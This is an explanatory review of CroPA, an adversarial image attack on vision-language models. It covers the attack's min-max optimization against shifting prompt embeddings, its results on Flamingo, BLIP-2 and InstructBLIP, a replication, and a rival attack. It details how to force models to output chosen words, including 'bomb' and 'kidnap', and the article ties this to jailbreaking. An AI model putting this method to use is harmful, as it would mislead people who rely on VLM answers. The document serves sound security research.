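# CroPA: adversarial images that mislead vision-language models across prompts

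## The question CroPA asks and how the method works

CroPA (Cross-Prompt Attack) makes changes to an image that a person should not notice but that cause an AI model to give the same wrong answer whatever a user asks about it. Luo, Gu and colleagues introduced the method in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (ICLR 2024). Most earlier attacks on vision-language models targeted a single task, such as captioning or answering questions about a picture. Luo and colleagues asked whether one altered image could mislead a model across a thousand different questions and instructions.

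### Vision-language models and their prompts

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The prompt sets the task, whereas older vision systems were built for one task, such as sorting pictures into categories. Given a street scene, a VLM can count the cars, name the scene in one word or write a caption. The prompts that Luo and colleagues wrote for their experiments range from "Can you spot any dogs in the image?" to "Create a headline for this image." Someone who tampers with an image beforehand cannot know which prompt the model will receive with it.

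Inside a VLM of this kind, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors of numbers, and a language model produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The language model processes the prompt as a list of vectors, one for each token, called the prompt embedding. CroPA relies on the fact that the numbers in an embedding can change by tiny amounts, as pixel values can, whereas a word can only be replaced by another word.

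Luo and colleagues attacked three VLMs: an open copy of Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The developers of each model joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model, kept the weights of both fixed, and trained only the connecting part. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, describes BLIP-2's design as "frozen backbones plus a trainable bridge". The three models' bridges differ in how much the prompt affects what the language model receives from the image, which matters for an attack that has to work under every prompt.

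Flamingo, a DeepMind model (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), condenses the vision encoder's output into 64 vectors and has new cross-attention layers between the existing layers of its language model. In these new layers, each position in the text draws on the 64 vectors and weights some more heavily than others. The image therefore enters the language model at several depths, and the text influences which parts of the visual information count.

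DeepMind kept Flamingo's weights private, so Luo and colleagues used OpenFlamingo-9B, an open replication that has had two versions. The report that the CroPA paper cites, *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), describes the second, which uses MPT-7B as its language model. But the attack's code repository, *CroPA_ICLR24* (Luo), specifies a checkpoint labelled "deprecated". This is the first version, which uses LLaMA 7B. Its developers released it in March 2023 (Awadalla and Gao, 2023, *Announcing OpenFlamingo*) and retired it three months later (Awadalla and Gao, 2023, *OpenFlamingo v2*). In their own evaluations, it scored 43.5% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, and its successor scored 52.7%, both without worked examples that included images. Anyone who repeats the CroPA experiments on the newer checkpoint is attacking a model built on MPT-7B instead of LLaMA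 7B.

BLIP-2 has a simpler connection. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) placed a small network called the Q-Former after the vision encoder. It holds 32 learned query vectors, each of which extracts some information from the encoder's output. A further layer converts the 32 results to the same size as the text vectors. They go in front of the prompt embedding, like 32 extra words, in the input to the language model, which is OPT-2.7b in the CroPA experiments. The extraction doesn't use the prompt, so a given image produces the same 32 vectors under every prompt.

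In *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), the Q-Former receives the prompt as well as the image, so it can extract different features from the same photograph for a question about colour and a question about counting. CroPA attacks the version that uses the language model Vicuna-7b. In principle, InstructBLIP is harder to attack than BLIP-2 because its image vectors vary with the prompt. In BLIP-2, an altered image produces the same vectors for every prompt, and only the language model's handling of them varies.

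### Adversarial images and the ways they transfer

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small, calculated change, called the image perturbation, that causes a model to make an error. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any single pixel value can change. Most CroPA experiments set ε to 16/255, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136. All pixels can change by the maximum amount at the same time.

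CroPA is a white-box attack, which means the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. The gradient shows whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the model closer to the answer the attacker wants. Attackers measure this closeness with the language-modelling loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text. If the target is "unknown", treated as one token, the loss is about 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1% and about 0.1 at 90%. For a longer target, the loss is the sum of the losses for each token.

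The standard way to use these gradients is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as close to the best that any gradient-based attacker can do. For an attacker who wants a particular answer, one round of it is

x′ ← Clip(x′ − α · sign(gradient of the loss))

where x′ is the altered image and α the step size. The sign function discards the magnitude of the gradient and keeps its direction, so each pixel value moves by the same small amount. The clipping then pushes any value that has left the budget back to its edge. With α at 1/255, the value that Luo and colleagues use in their appendix, a pixel needs at least sixteen rounds to exhaust a budget of 16/255.

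Researchers have long known that adversarial images can work outside the conditions under which they were made. The best-studied case is transfer across models, in which an image made to fool one network also fools another, often of a different design. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) review this case in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. In transfer across images, one fixed perturbation causes errors when added to many different pictures. Luo and colleagues added transfer across prompts, where the model and the picture stay the same and only the text changes. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), a replication of their work, distinguishes the three as cross-model, cross-image and cross-prompt transferability.

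CroPA considers a cross-prompt attacker, who has the model's weights and the image but does not know what question will be asked, whereas a cross-model attacker does not have the weights of the model under attack. For example, a cross-prompt attacker might post a photograph online, expecting other people to run it through a known open-weight model. The attacker may want to deceive them or, in the protective use that Luo and colleagues also propose, keep private details from them. Success in this setting does not show whether the attack would work on a model whose weights the attacker does not have.

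### What counts as success

In a targeted attack, the altered image must make the model produce one chosen target text under any prompt. The default target in the CroPA experiments is "unknown". Luo and colleagues chose it to avoid words that VLMs often give as answers anyway. If the target were "yes" and a model already answered "yes" to half of all questions, the attack would be counted as successful on those questions even if the altered image had no effect. In a non-targeted attack, the altered image only has to make the model give a different answer from the one it gives for the unaltered image.

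The attack success rate (ASR) measures both targeted and non-targeted attacks. It is the share of image-and-prompt pairs on which the attack succeeds, from 0 to 1. The targeted criterion is much stricter because the output must match the target text exactly. If the target is "unknown", the reply "The answer is unknown" counts as a failure. So does a nonsensical reply that misinforms the user just as badly, which means an attack with a low targeted ASR can still do a good deal of damage. The non-targeted criterion is too lenient because it counts any difference in wording as a success. A caption that changes from "a dog on a beach" to "a dog at the beach" counts, even though it is still accurate.

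When Luo and colleagues posed the cross-prompt question, no established method existed to compare with, so they defined two baselines of their own. Write x for the clean image, δ for the image perturbation, p for a prompt, T for the target text, f for the VLM and L for the loss. Single-P optimizes the perturbation on one prompt:

minimize over δ: L(f(x + δ, p), T)

Multi-P does the same for a list of k prompts, ten by default, and adds up the losses:

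minimize over δ: L(f(x + δ, p₁), T) + … + L(f(x + δ, pₖ), T)

For a non-targeted attack, the attacker maximizes the loss on the model's original answer, f(x, p), instead of minimizing the loss on T.

Multi-P is the obvious remedy for an attack that works on only one question, but its sum covers only the prompts on its list. An image perturbation can reach a low total by exploiting whatever the ten training prompts have in common. Longer lists help somewhat, but every prompt is still text, which Luo and colleagues give as Multi-P's limitation in their conference slides. Sentences occupy scattered points in the space of possible embeddings, and Multi-P never tests the image between or beyond those points.

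### A contest between image and prompt

CroPA keeps the list of prompts but lets each of them shift during optimization, in whatever direction hurts the attack most. To every prompt embedding it adds a prompt perturbation, written η here, and the objective becomes

minimize over δ, maximize over η: L(f(x + δ, p + η), T)

The image perturbation lowers the loss on the target text while the prompt perturbation raises it. For non-targeted attacks, both directions are reversed. Because the prompt perturbation opposes the attack, the image perturbation has to succeed under harder conditions than it will meet later. A prompt perturbation that helped would weaken the attack, because the image would come to rely on it, and it is absent when a user types a question.

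CroPA's objective takes its form from research on defending against adversarial attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained robust classifiers by adjusting the network's weights to minimize a loss while an attacker changed the image to maximize it. CroPA instead adjusts the image perturbation to minimize a loss while the prompt perturbation is adjusted to maximize it. Luo and colleagues draw this connection when they describe larger prompt steps as a stronger adversary for the image.

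Their Algorithm 1 alternates between the two sides. It needs a set of prompts, a number of steps K, a step size for the image (α₁) and one for the prompts (α₂), and an interval N. Each step runs as follows:

1. Draw one prompt at random from the set. If it has not come up before, create an adjustable copy of its embedding.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and move every pixel value by α₁ in the direction that lowers the loss.
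3. If the step number is a multiple of N, compute the gradient with respect to the prompt embedding, and move every number in the adjustable copy by α₂ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip the image back into the budget.

The algorithm thus updates the image N times for each prompt update, and a given prompt changes only if it is drawn at a step when prompts are updated. The adjustable copy of each prompt is kept between draws, so its changes, which work against those made to the image, accumulate over the run. After K steps, the algorithm returns only the altered image.

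At test time, CroPA drops the prompt perturbations and gives the model the altered image with an unmodified prompt, so the attacker needs no access to the text. Any measured success therefore comes from the image alone rather than from changes to the prompt.

The pseudo-code differs in places from the description in the body of the paper. The most serious mismatch is in steps 2 and 3, where Algorithm 1 computes the gradients with the clean prompt instead of the adjustable copy. If the algorithm were run as written, the copy would change every N steps but never affect the image, and CroPA would amount to Multi-P with one randomly drawn prompt per step. Luo and colleagues can hardly have run this version. Their text has both perturbations added before the model computes its output, their objective contains p + η, and the version as written would not explain why CroPA beat Multi-P. Mądry and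 colleagues' treatment of min-max problems supports the same reading, since they take the gradient for the outer minimization at the point found by the inner maximization, which here is the perturbed prompt. Mittal and colleagues reprint the two gradient lines unchanged.

The CroPA paper's text and pseudo-code also differ on the starting point, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between them. In the text, both perturbations begin as random noise, while in Algorithm 1 the image begins unaltered and each prompt copy begins equal to its original. Mittal and colleagues repeat the inconsistency when they criticize CroPA for its random start a page after reproducing pseudo-code that has none. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached very similar losses from many random starting points, but they were attacking small image classifiers, and Mittal and colleagues consider CroPA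 sensitive to how it begins.

Another gap is that Algorithm 1 clips the image but sets no bound on the prompt perturbation. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the inner maximization always ranges over a stated set of allowed changes. Without such a set, the CroPA objective requires an image that produces the target text under any embedding, including ones that resemble no sentence, and probably no image can do that. In practice, the number and size of the steps limit how far the prompts move. In a run with 1,000 steps, ten prompts and N = 1, each prompt moves about 100 times, so with α₂ at 0.001 no number in its embedding can change by more than about 0.1. Raising N to 10 cuts that limit to about 0.01. The limit therefore depends on α₂, N and K together. Luo and colleagues report that the N = 1 variant fails to converge if α₂ is too large.

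A toy example, not taken from the paper, shows what the contest accomplishes. Suppose an image change has two parts, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The pull toward the target text is 0.5a + tb, where t is a number representing the prompt, and the attack works when the pull is above 0. The effect of a is the same for every prompt, but the effect of b depends on t and reverses when t changes sign.

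Training Multi-P on two prompts, with t = 0.4 and t = 0.8, sets a = b = 1 because both parts help on both prompts. The pulls are then 0.9 and 1.3. On a new prompt with t = −1, the pull is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the attack fails.

Each training prompt can now move by up to 1 to weaken the attack. If b is positive, the prompts shift down to t = −0.6 and t = −0.2, where b reduces the pull. If b is negative, they shift up to t = 1.4 and t = 1.8, where b reduces it even more. The best choice is therefore a = 1 and b = 0, which gives a pull of 0.5 on every prompt, including t = −1. Optimizing against moving prompts removes the part of the change that depended on the prompt, but it also lowers the pull on the original training prompts from 0.9 and 1.3 to 0.5.

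The result also depends on how far the prompts can move. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, they could only reach t = −0.1 and t = 0.3. Across the two prompts, b would still help more than it hurt, so the best choice would again be a = b = 1, and the attack would still fail at t = −1. The best choice changes at a limit of 0.6. The bound missing from Algorithm 1 therefore matters, because CroPA does no better than Multi-P if the prompts move too little. The example also assumes that something like a exists. If the pull were tb alone, no image change, however it was found, could work on prompts with both positive and negative t. Experiments are needed to show whether real VLMs offer an attacker anything like a.

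## The authors' experiments on Flamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP

Luo and colleagues tested for this effect on photographs from the validation set of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They altered each photograph, gave it to a VLM with many different prompts and counted how often the model produced the target text.

The prompts fall into four groups. General questions apply to any image ("Are umbrellas discernible in the image?"), while image-specific questions, from the VQA-v2 dataset, are about one image. Classification prompts ask for a label and captioning prompts for a description. Luo and colleagues wrote nearly 200 general questions themselves, most of which call for a yes, a no or a number, and about 80 prompts each for classification and captioning. Some are fanciful, such as "If this image could speak, what would it say?"

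By default, the experiments used ten training prompts, the target "unknown" and a budget of 16/255. Each ASR is an average over three runs, and the overall figure is the plain average of the four groups. The standard deviations between runs are mostly about 0.01 or less, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredths between two methods. They don't measure how much the results would change with other photographs, and the paper doesn't report how many photographs were used or whether the test prompts exclude the training prompts. Any overlap between the prompts would inflate the rates, most of all in the runs with a hundred training prompts, though it would help Multi-P as well as CroPA.

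### Success rates by model and task

The table gives the overall targeted ASR for the two models whose results Luo and colleagues present in tables. The baseline is Single-P in the first row and Multi-P in the others.

| Training prompts | Flamingo, baseline | Flamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, baseline | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
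| 50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Multi-P does not improve with more than ten prompts on either model. CroPA keeps improving slowly, and with five prompts it already beats Multi-P with a hundred. The first row is the cleanest comparison, because both methods start from the same single prompt and differ only in whether its embedding changes, which doubles the ASR on Flamingo.

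The paper gives InstructBLIP's results only in a plot, so the values here are approximate. They range from roughly 0.3 to 0.9, much like BLIP-2's, and CroPA scores highest at every number of prompts. InstructBLIP's image vectors vary with the prompt, but this seems to give it little protection.

On Flamingo, success rates vary widely between tasks. With ten prompts, CroPA's success rate is 0.98 on image-specific questions (against 0.86 for Multi-P), 0.92 on general questions (0.67), 0.70 on classification (0.64) and 0.34 on captioning (0.31). More than half of CroPA's overall lead comes from the general questions, and it is barely ahead on captioning. With five prompts, it is slightly behind Multi-P on classification, at 0.56 against 0.57.

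CroPA averages 0.74 on Flamingo, but it almost always works on questions and usually fails on captions. One likely reason is that "unknown" is a natural reply to a short question, whereas a caption normally begins with a phrase such as "a man on". But this can't be the whole explanation, because CroPA's results on BLIP-2 are nearly even across the four groups, from 0.82 to 0.90.

### The choice of target text

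Luo and colleagues repeated the Flamingo experiment with other target texts, again with ten prompts.

| Target text | Multi-P | CroPA |
|--|--|--|
| metaphor | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| I am sorry | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| I need a new phone | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| unknown | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| very good | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| too late | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| not sure | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| I do not know | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| I cannot answer | 0.37 | 0.45 |

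CroPA leads in every row, by margins ranging from 0.02 to 0.24. For "I need a new phone", Multi-P is ahead on two of the four tasks: classification (0.85 against 0.77) and, narrowly, image-specific questions.

From these results, Luo and colleagues conclude that success is unlikely to depend on the target's meaning or length, and that word frequency doesn't matter either. Their counterexamples do rule out simple rules. "Metaphor" is a far stranger answer than "not sure" but works much better, and a five-word sentence about a phone beats several shorter targets. However, nine texts are too few to establish that meaning is irrelevant, and the three lowest rates all belong to phrases people use to decline to answer, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. "Unknown" and "I am sorry" are close to them in meaning and do well, so the pattern may be an accident. The paper's table also spells one target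 "I do not knnow". If the experiment contained the same typo, that target was harder to produce than the correctly spelled phrase would have been.

Three further targets were "suicide", "kidnap" and "bomb", for which CroPA reached 0.86, 0.90 and 0.84. Luo and colleagues call these words "harmful instructions" and relate the result to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. The connection is weak, because the exact-match rule counts a reply as a success only if it consists of the target word alone, and the word "bomb" doesn't tell anyone how to build one. The experiment shows that an attacker can force a model to output a chosen word, including an alarming one. That could do harm in other ways, for instance if a model that screens photographs of luggage reported a bomb that was not there.

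### Smaller budgets, added images and non-targeted attacks

When the limit on pixel changes is halved from 16/255 to 8/255, CroPA's overall rate on Flamingo falls from 0.74 to 0.45 and Multi-P's from 0.62 to 0.39. CroPA keeps its lead on both kinds of question, but Multi-P is ahead on classification (0.56 against 0.48) and captioning (0.06 against 0.03). The advantage of moving prompts therefore depends partly on how much the image can be changed. Doubling the original limit to 32/255 raises CroPA's overall rate by only 0.01 and lowers its classification rate from 0.70 to 0.59. Luo and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible but report no test with human viewers, so it is unclear how visible a change of 16/255 is in practice.

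Another experiment changed the context instead of the wording. Flamingo accepts worked examples, which are other images and their texts placed before the user's own. Luo and colleagues optimized the altered images without examples and then tested them with two. CroPA's overall success rate fell from 0.74 to 0.70, while Multi-P's fell from 0.62 to 0.54. CroPA's rate fell by 0.08 on both general questions and captioning but rose by 0.06 on classification. This is useful evidence that CroPA's images remain more effective than Multi-P's when the input differs from that used in optimization.

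The non-targeted results are less impressive than they first appear. With ten prompts, CroPA changed the model's answer in 0.74 of cases and Multi-P in 0.66. (The paper does not name the model.) With one prompt, the figures were 0.63 for CroPA and 0.61 for Single-P. An image perturbation optimized on a single question can therefore change most answers to other questions, although it rarely forces a chosen one. With one prompt, captions changed more often than other outputs, as one would expect when any difference in wording counts as a change. Single-P was slightly ahead on captions, at 0.76 against CroPA's 0.74. Luo and colleagues give no figure for random noise of the same size, so one can't tell how many of the changed captions required an attack.

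Non-targeted CroPA changed only 62% of the answers to general questions. Targeted CroPA made Flamingo reply "unknown" to 92% of such questions and BLIP-2 to 86%, and nearly all of those replies must also differ from the original answer. An attacker who only wants wrong answers may therefore do better with a fixed target, possibly because the non-targeted objective pushes the model away from a different answer for each training prompt and so gives the optimization no single output to converge on.

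Luo and colleagues also measured the targeted ASR every 200 iterations from 300 to 1,900. Single-P hardly improves after 300. CroPA passes 0.6 after about 500 iterations, whereas Multi-P takes more than 1,000, and both can still improve after that. This compares the methods by number of steps, not computing time. If they summed all ten losses at every Multi-P step, as its formula requires, each step took more computation than a CroPA step, which uses a single prompt, and the comparison understates CroPA's advantage. CroPA's lead may be small in very short runs. In *Say What I Want! Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision Language Models*, Fu, Liu and colleagues ran 200 iterations on InstructBLIP and measured 49.5% for CroPA, 46.0% for Multi-P and 21.5% for Single-P.

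### Does CroPA cover more of the embedding space?

Luo and colleagues argue that CroPA does better because its moving prompts cover parts of the embedding space that no list of sentences reaches, so the altered image works over a wider region. They offer two pieces of evidence for this.

The first is a pair of plots made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that is designed to keep near neighbours together. Luo and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each prompt into one vector and plotted the results. In one plot, the perturbed prompts hardly overlap with the originals. In the other, they drew one ellipse around a set of prompts and its perturbed versions, and a second around the same set and an additional set of ordinary prompts. The ellipse that contains the perturbed versions is larger. In their conference slides, they present this as the explanation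 for CroPA's success.

A t-SNE plot cannot support a claim about the size of a region. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that the strength of the separation between groups can't always be inferred from such a plot. Their proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data leaves the possible plots unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups, so points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 104, so points in different groups are only about 1.5% farther apart, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same plot.

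Bergam and colleagues also proved that datasets with almost identical distances can produce completely different plots. The gap between original and perturbed prompts could therefore reflect a large or tiny shift, and the area of an ellipse does not measure how much of the original space the prompts cover. The coverage claim may still be true, but distances in the full embedding space would have tested it better, and the CroPA paper doesn't report them.

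As a second piece of evidence, Luo and colleagues turned the perturbed embeddings back into text. They matched each perturbed token vector to the entry in the language model's vocabulary with the smallest angle to it, and every match was the original token. They take this as support for coverage, since no list of sentences could include the perturbed vectors.

That argument is correct about Multi-P, but it doesn't explain why CroPA works on new prompts. The perturbed prompts cover the region around ten sentences, but they do not reach the embeddings of other ordinary sentences, such as the test prompts or the prompts that users will type. If the perturbed version of "Can you spot any dogs in the image?" still decodes to the same words, the optimization has not reached "Create a headline for this image."

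A more plausible account is that the opposition itself matters, as it did in the toy example with a and b. The doubled ASR with a single training prompt fits this account, and so do some observations in the paper's appendix. There, Luo and colleagues varied the prompt step size in a variant that they call CroPA-joint, which updates the image and the prompt equally often (N = 1). They tried five prompt steps from 0.000001 to 0.01:

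- At 0.01, the loss fell for about a hundred iterations but the optimization then failed to converge, and the ASR was the lowest of the five.
- At 0.001, the ASR was the highest, although the final loss was not the lowest.
- At 0.000001, where the prompts barely move, the ASR rose most slowly.

Luo and colleagues also saw the loss increase slightly at around 500 iterations while the attack success rate (ASR) rose sharply. If harder training conditions improve the adversarial image, one would expect a higher loss on the perturbed prompts alongside better results on unmodified ones. Luo and colleagues make this argument, and their data support it better than the plots support the coverage explanation.

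Testing random changes to the prompt embeddings, of the same size as CroPA's, could have separated the two explanations, but the paper does not include this control. Random changes would also spread the prompts over more of the space, but they would not oppose the image. If they worked as well as CroPA's, coverage would be the better explanation, and if they did little, the contest between prompts and image would be. Fu and colleagues suggest another factor, that gradients from dissimilar prompts conflict and make the updates to the image unstable.

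With ten training prompts, CroPA-joint scores 0.71 on Flamingo and 0.80 on BLIP-2, while the version that updates the prompts less often scores 0.74 and 0.86. CroPA-joint is slightly ahead on Flamingo's classification prompts, at 0.73 against 0.70. Most of the gain over Multi-P therefore comes from having opposed prompts at all, and the update interval N adds a smaller improvement. Luo and colleagues attribute that improvement to greater tolerance of large prompt steps. They do not report the N or the prompt step size used for their main results, so readers cannot work out how far the prompts moved, which both explanations depend on.

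### Transfer to other models and images

Success across prompts hardly carries over to other models. When Luo and colleagues optimized CroPA images on BLIP-2 and tested them on InstructBLIP, the overall targeted ASR was 0.08. In the opposite direction it was 0.06. The corresponding rates for Multi-P were 0.02 and 0.04. CroPA did best on classification, at 0.15 and 0.13. Its rates on general questions were only 0.00 and 0.01, although it does very well on them against the model used for optimization.

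BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP are an easy case for transfer because InstructBLIP builds on BLIP-2's design. Mittal and colleagues describe their vision encoders as similar, although the language models differ. If the altered image worked mainly by corrupting the vision encoder's output, more of its effect would probably transfer. The low rates suggest that a targeted CroPA image exploits how a particular model converts and reads that output. The rates were near 0 between models with very different designs, such as Flamingo and BLIP-2.

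Attack success rates were also near 0 in tests of transfer across both prompts and images, so an attacker has to run the optimization again for each image. Luo and colleagues suggest optimizing one perturbation over many images, a method from earlier research on image classifiers, but leave this to future work.

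## Independent replication and rival attacks

The evidence so far comes mostly from Luo and colleagues, who designed CroPA. In 2025 Mittal and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Technology, Roorkee, repeated the main experiments using Luo and colleagues' code and the same random seeds. This tests whether the code yields the published numbers, but it would not expose a mistake in the code. According to Mittal and colleagues' code page, the work won a best paper award at that year's Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Other groups have run CroPA as a baseline for their own new attacks. Their results are more independent, though researchers who present a new attack have little reason to tune an old one.

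### Four claims tested on Flamingo

Mittal and colleagues examined four claims and marked all four as reproduced. The central claim is that CroPA works across prompts for many target texts. With the target "unknown", they measured targeted rates of 0.77 for CroPA, 0.61 for Multi-P and 0.29 for Single-P, compared with 0.74, 0.62 and 0.22 in the original. The table gives overall targeted rates for the six targets they tried, with leads calculated before rounding.

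| Target text | Multi-P | CroPA | CroPA's lead | Lead in the original |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| metaphor | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| I am sorry | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| unknown | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| very good | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| too late | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| not sure | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

CroPA wins every time, but its average lead is 0.10 instead of 0.14, mainly because Multi-P did slightly better than before.

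Mittal and colleagues also endorse the conclusion that a target's meaning doesn't matter, but their own results give it little support. Of the three refusal phrases that did worst in the original paper, they tested only "not sure", and it came last again. They also say that CroPA does poorly on classification and captioning with abstract targets such as "too late", which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

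The two sets of results diverge on captioning. For "not sure", CroPA's success rate on captioning prompts was 0.001, compared with 0.17 in the original, which accounts for most of the difference in its overall rate. This gap is surprising given that both used the same code and seeds. Exact matching may partly explain it, because a small shift in the probability of a caption's first word could turn nearly every success into a failure.

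The replication differs even more from the original in the test with two worked examples. Adding the examples cut CroPA's captioning success rate from 0.42 to 0.03 in the replication, whereas Luo and colleagues still found 0.26. The rate on questions barely changed. CroPA kept an overall lead over Multi-P, 0.66 to 0.57, so Mittal and colleagues count the claim as reproduced. But CroPA lost more than Multi-P when the examples were added (0.11 against 0.04), whereas in the original it lost less (0.04 against 0.08). The replication therefore supports the finding that CroPA's images do better than Multi-P's in a changed context, but not the finding that they lose less from the change.

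Mittal and colleagues also found that Multi-P levelled off below CroPA as training prompts were added. With more iterations, CroPA's overall success rate again rose, but the rates for individual tasks were unstable. Mittal and colleagues used Flamingo, while Luo and colleagues show only the overall curve and don't say which model it describes. If the rates for single tasks fluctuate during a run, the success rate reported for captioning or classification depends partly on when the run stops.

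The replication fills one gap in the original paper, which gives no figure for how far the prompts moved. For Flamingo with ten prompts, Mittal and colleagues list a prompt step of 0.01, one update every 30 iterations and a limit of 0.27 on the change to any number in an embedding. For later experiments on Flamingo and BLIP-2, they report that prompt updates stop after iteration 300 of 1,701. If the same schedule applied throughout the experiments, no number in an embedding could change by more than 0.1, well short of the limit. The prompts would also stay fixed for more than four-fifths of the run, so they and the image would be optimised against each other only at the start. The list may contain errors, however, because it includes a loss computed on image features, which CroPA does not use.

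It is also unclear whether the test prompts exclude the training prompts. Mittal and colleagues write that they tested on "target prompts distinct from those used during training", but they also use "target prompts" for the target texts, so they may mean those instead.

Mittal and colleagues had to make substantial repairs to the code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which produced runtime errors, and they could not reach the original authors. Altering 50 images took over six hours on a GPU with 48 GB of memory, or about seven minutes per image. The study used about 140 GPU hours in total. Three separate CroPA runs for each of the six Flamingo targets would have taken about 108 of those hours, so the three runs behind each average may have been repeated evaluations of the same altered images.

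### The replicators' modifications and transfer tests

Mittal and colleagues went on to propose three changes to CroPA:

- Instead of starting from noise, the attack starts from a change that makes the photograph resemble a generated picture of the target in the eyes of the vision encoder. They report that this raises the average targeted rate on BLIP-2 from 0.80 to 0.92.
- An extra loss term pulls features inside the vision encoder towards those of such a picture. For the target "bomb", the rate rises from 0.84 to 0.97 on BLIP-2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 on Flamingo.
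- To find one perturbation that works on many photographs, they blend the training photographs with one another. The non-targeted rate on new images rises from 0.44 to 0.71.

The evidence for the better starting point has a serious flaw. In the table that compares it with ordinary CroPA on BLIP-2, the baseline rows for the targets "unknown" and "I am sorry" match the Flamingo rows in an earlier table to four decimal places on every task. Two different models would not produce the same eight success rates for each target, so these rows seem to compare a modified attack on BLIP-2 with an unmodified attack on Flamingo. These targets also show the largest gains, 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the other three.

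Even there, some of the data look doubtful. The BLIP-2 Multi-P rows for "very good" and "too late" each match, on three of four tasks, a row the paper gives for "bomb" on Flamingo. On BLIP-2, only "bomb" has baselines without such overlaps, and its gain is 0.08. A better starting point probably helps, but by about half as much as the highest figures suggest.

*CroPA++*, listed under the NeurIPS workshop "Reliable ML from Unreliable Data", describes the same three changes, tested on the same four models. It is almost certainly a version of the same study, so it does not count as a second replication.

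Mittal and colleagues also tested whether CroPA images carry over to other models. Images optimized on BLIP-2 had success rates of 0.51 on InstructBLIP, 0.30 on LLaVA (a VLM that passes image features to its language model through a simple projection layer) and 0.14 on Flamingo. The 0.51 is not comparable with the 0.08 that Luo and colleagues found for the same pair of models, because theirs is a targeted rate and the 0.51 is non-targeted. If InstructBLIP counts three dogs in the altered photograph instead of two, that is a success only in the non-targeted test, so the same set of images could produce both figures.

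Like Luo and colleagues, Mittal and colleagues report no test with random noise, but Multi-P images with the same perturbation budget reached only 0.23. Random noise would probably do no better, so a good part of CroPA's effect on InstructBLIP is likely real. However, the paper defines a successful attack inconsistently. In one passage, the answer must differ from the one for the clean image, and in another, the model must miss the correct answer. For images optimized on Flamingo, CroPA's results on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP are about 0.03 in one table and exactly 0 in another.

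The rate of 0.44 for one perturbation applied to new images is also non-targeted, and it is the best result from several points in the run. The classification and captioning rates in this experiment are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that the test was very small. Mittal and colleagues conclude that optimizing over many images, as Luo and colleagues had suggested, helps only partly, because the perturbation still depends on the details of the photographs used to make it.

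### The disagreement over the Contextual-Injection Attack

*Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness in CroPA's images. The model often still recognizes what the photograph shows, as in one of the paper's examples, where the target is "poison" and the photograph shows a horse. When asked to categorize the image, BLIP-2 replied "the horse is eating the poison".

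Their remedy is the Contextual-Injection Attack (CIA). A VLM's language model computes next-token probabilities at every input position, although only those at the end determine the answer. CIA uses all of them to alter the image so that the target word becomes likely at the image positions, a sentence such as "this image shows a dog" becomes likely at the prompt positions, and the answer mentions the target. CIA does not alter the prompts, so it lacks CroPA's competition between image and prompt perturbations.

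Across 21 target words on BLIP-2, Yang and colleagues report an average of 0.84 for CIA and 0.68 for CroPA. CroPA did better on only one word, "bad". Mittal and colleagues, who included CIA as a baseline, found the reverse. Both groups tested "bomb" on BLIP-2:

| Method | Yang and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues |
|--|--|--|
| Multi-P | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| CroPA | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| CIA | 0.94 | 0.42 |

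The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain this. Mittal and colleagues used photographs from MS-COCO, and Yang and colleagues used the VQA dataset, whose photographs also come from MS-COCO. Both groups took their prompts from the CroPA paper. Yang and colleagues seem to have left out the image-specific questions, but that should matter little because CroPA's original results on BLIP-2 were nearly equal across tasks.

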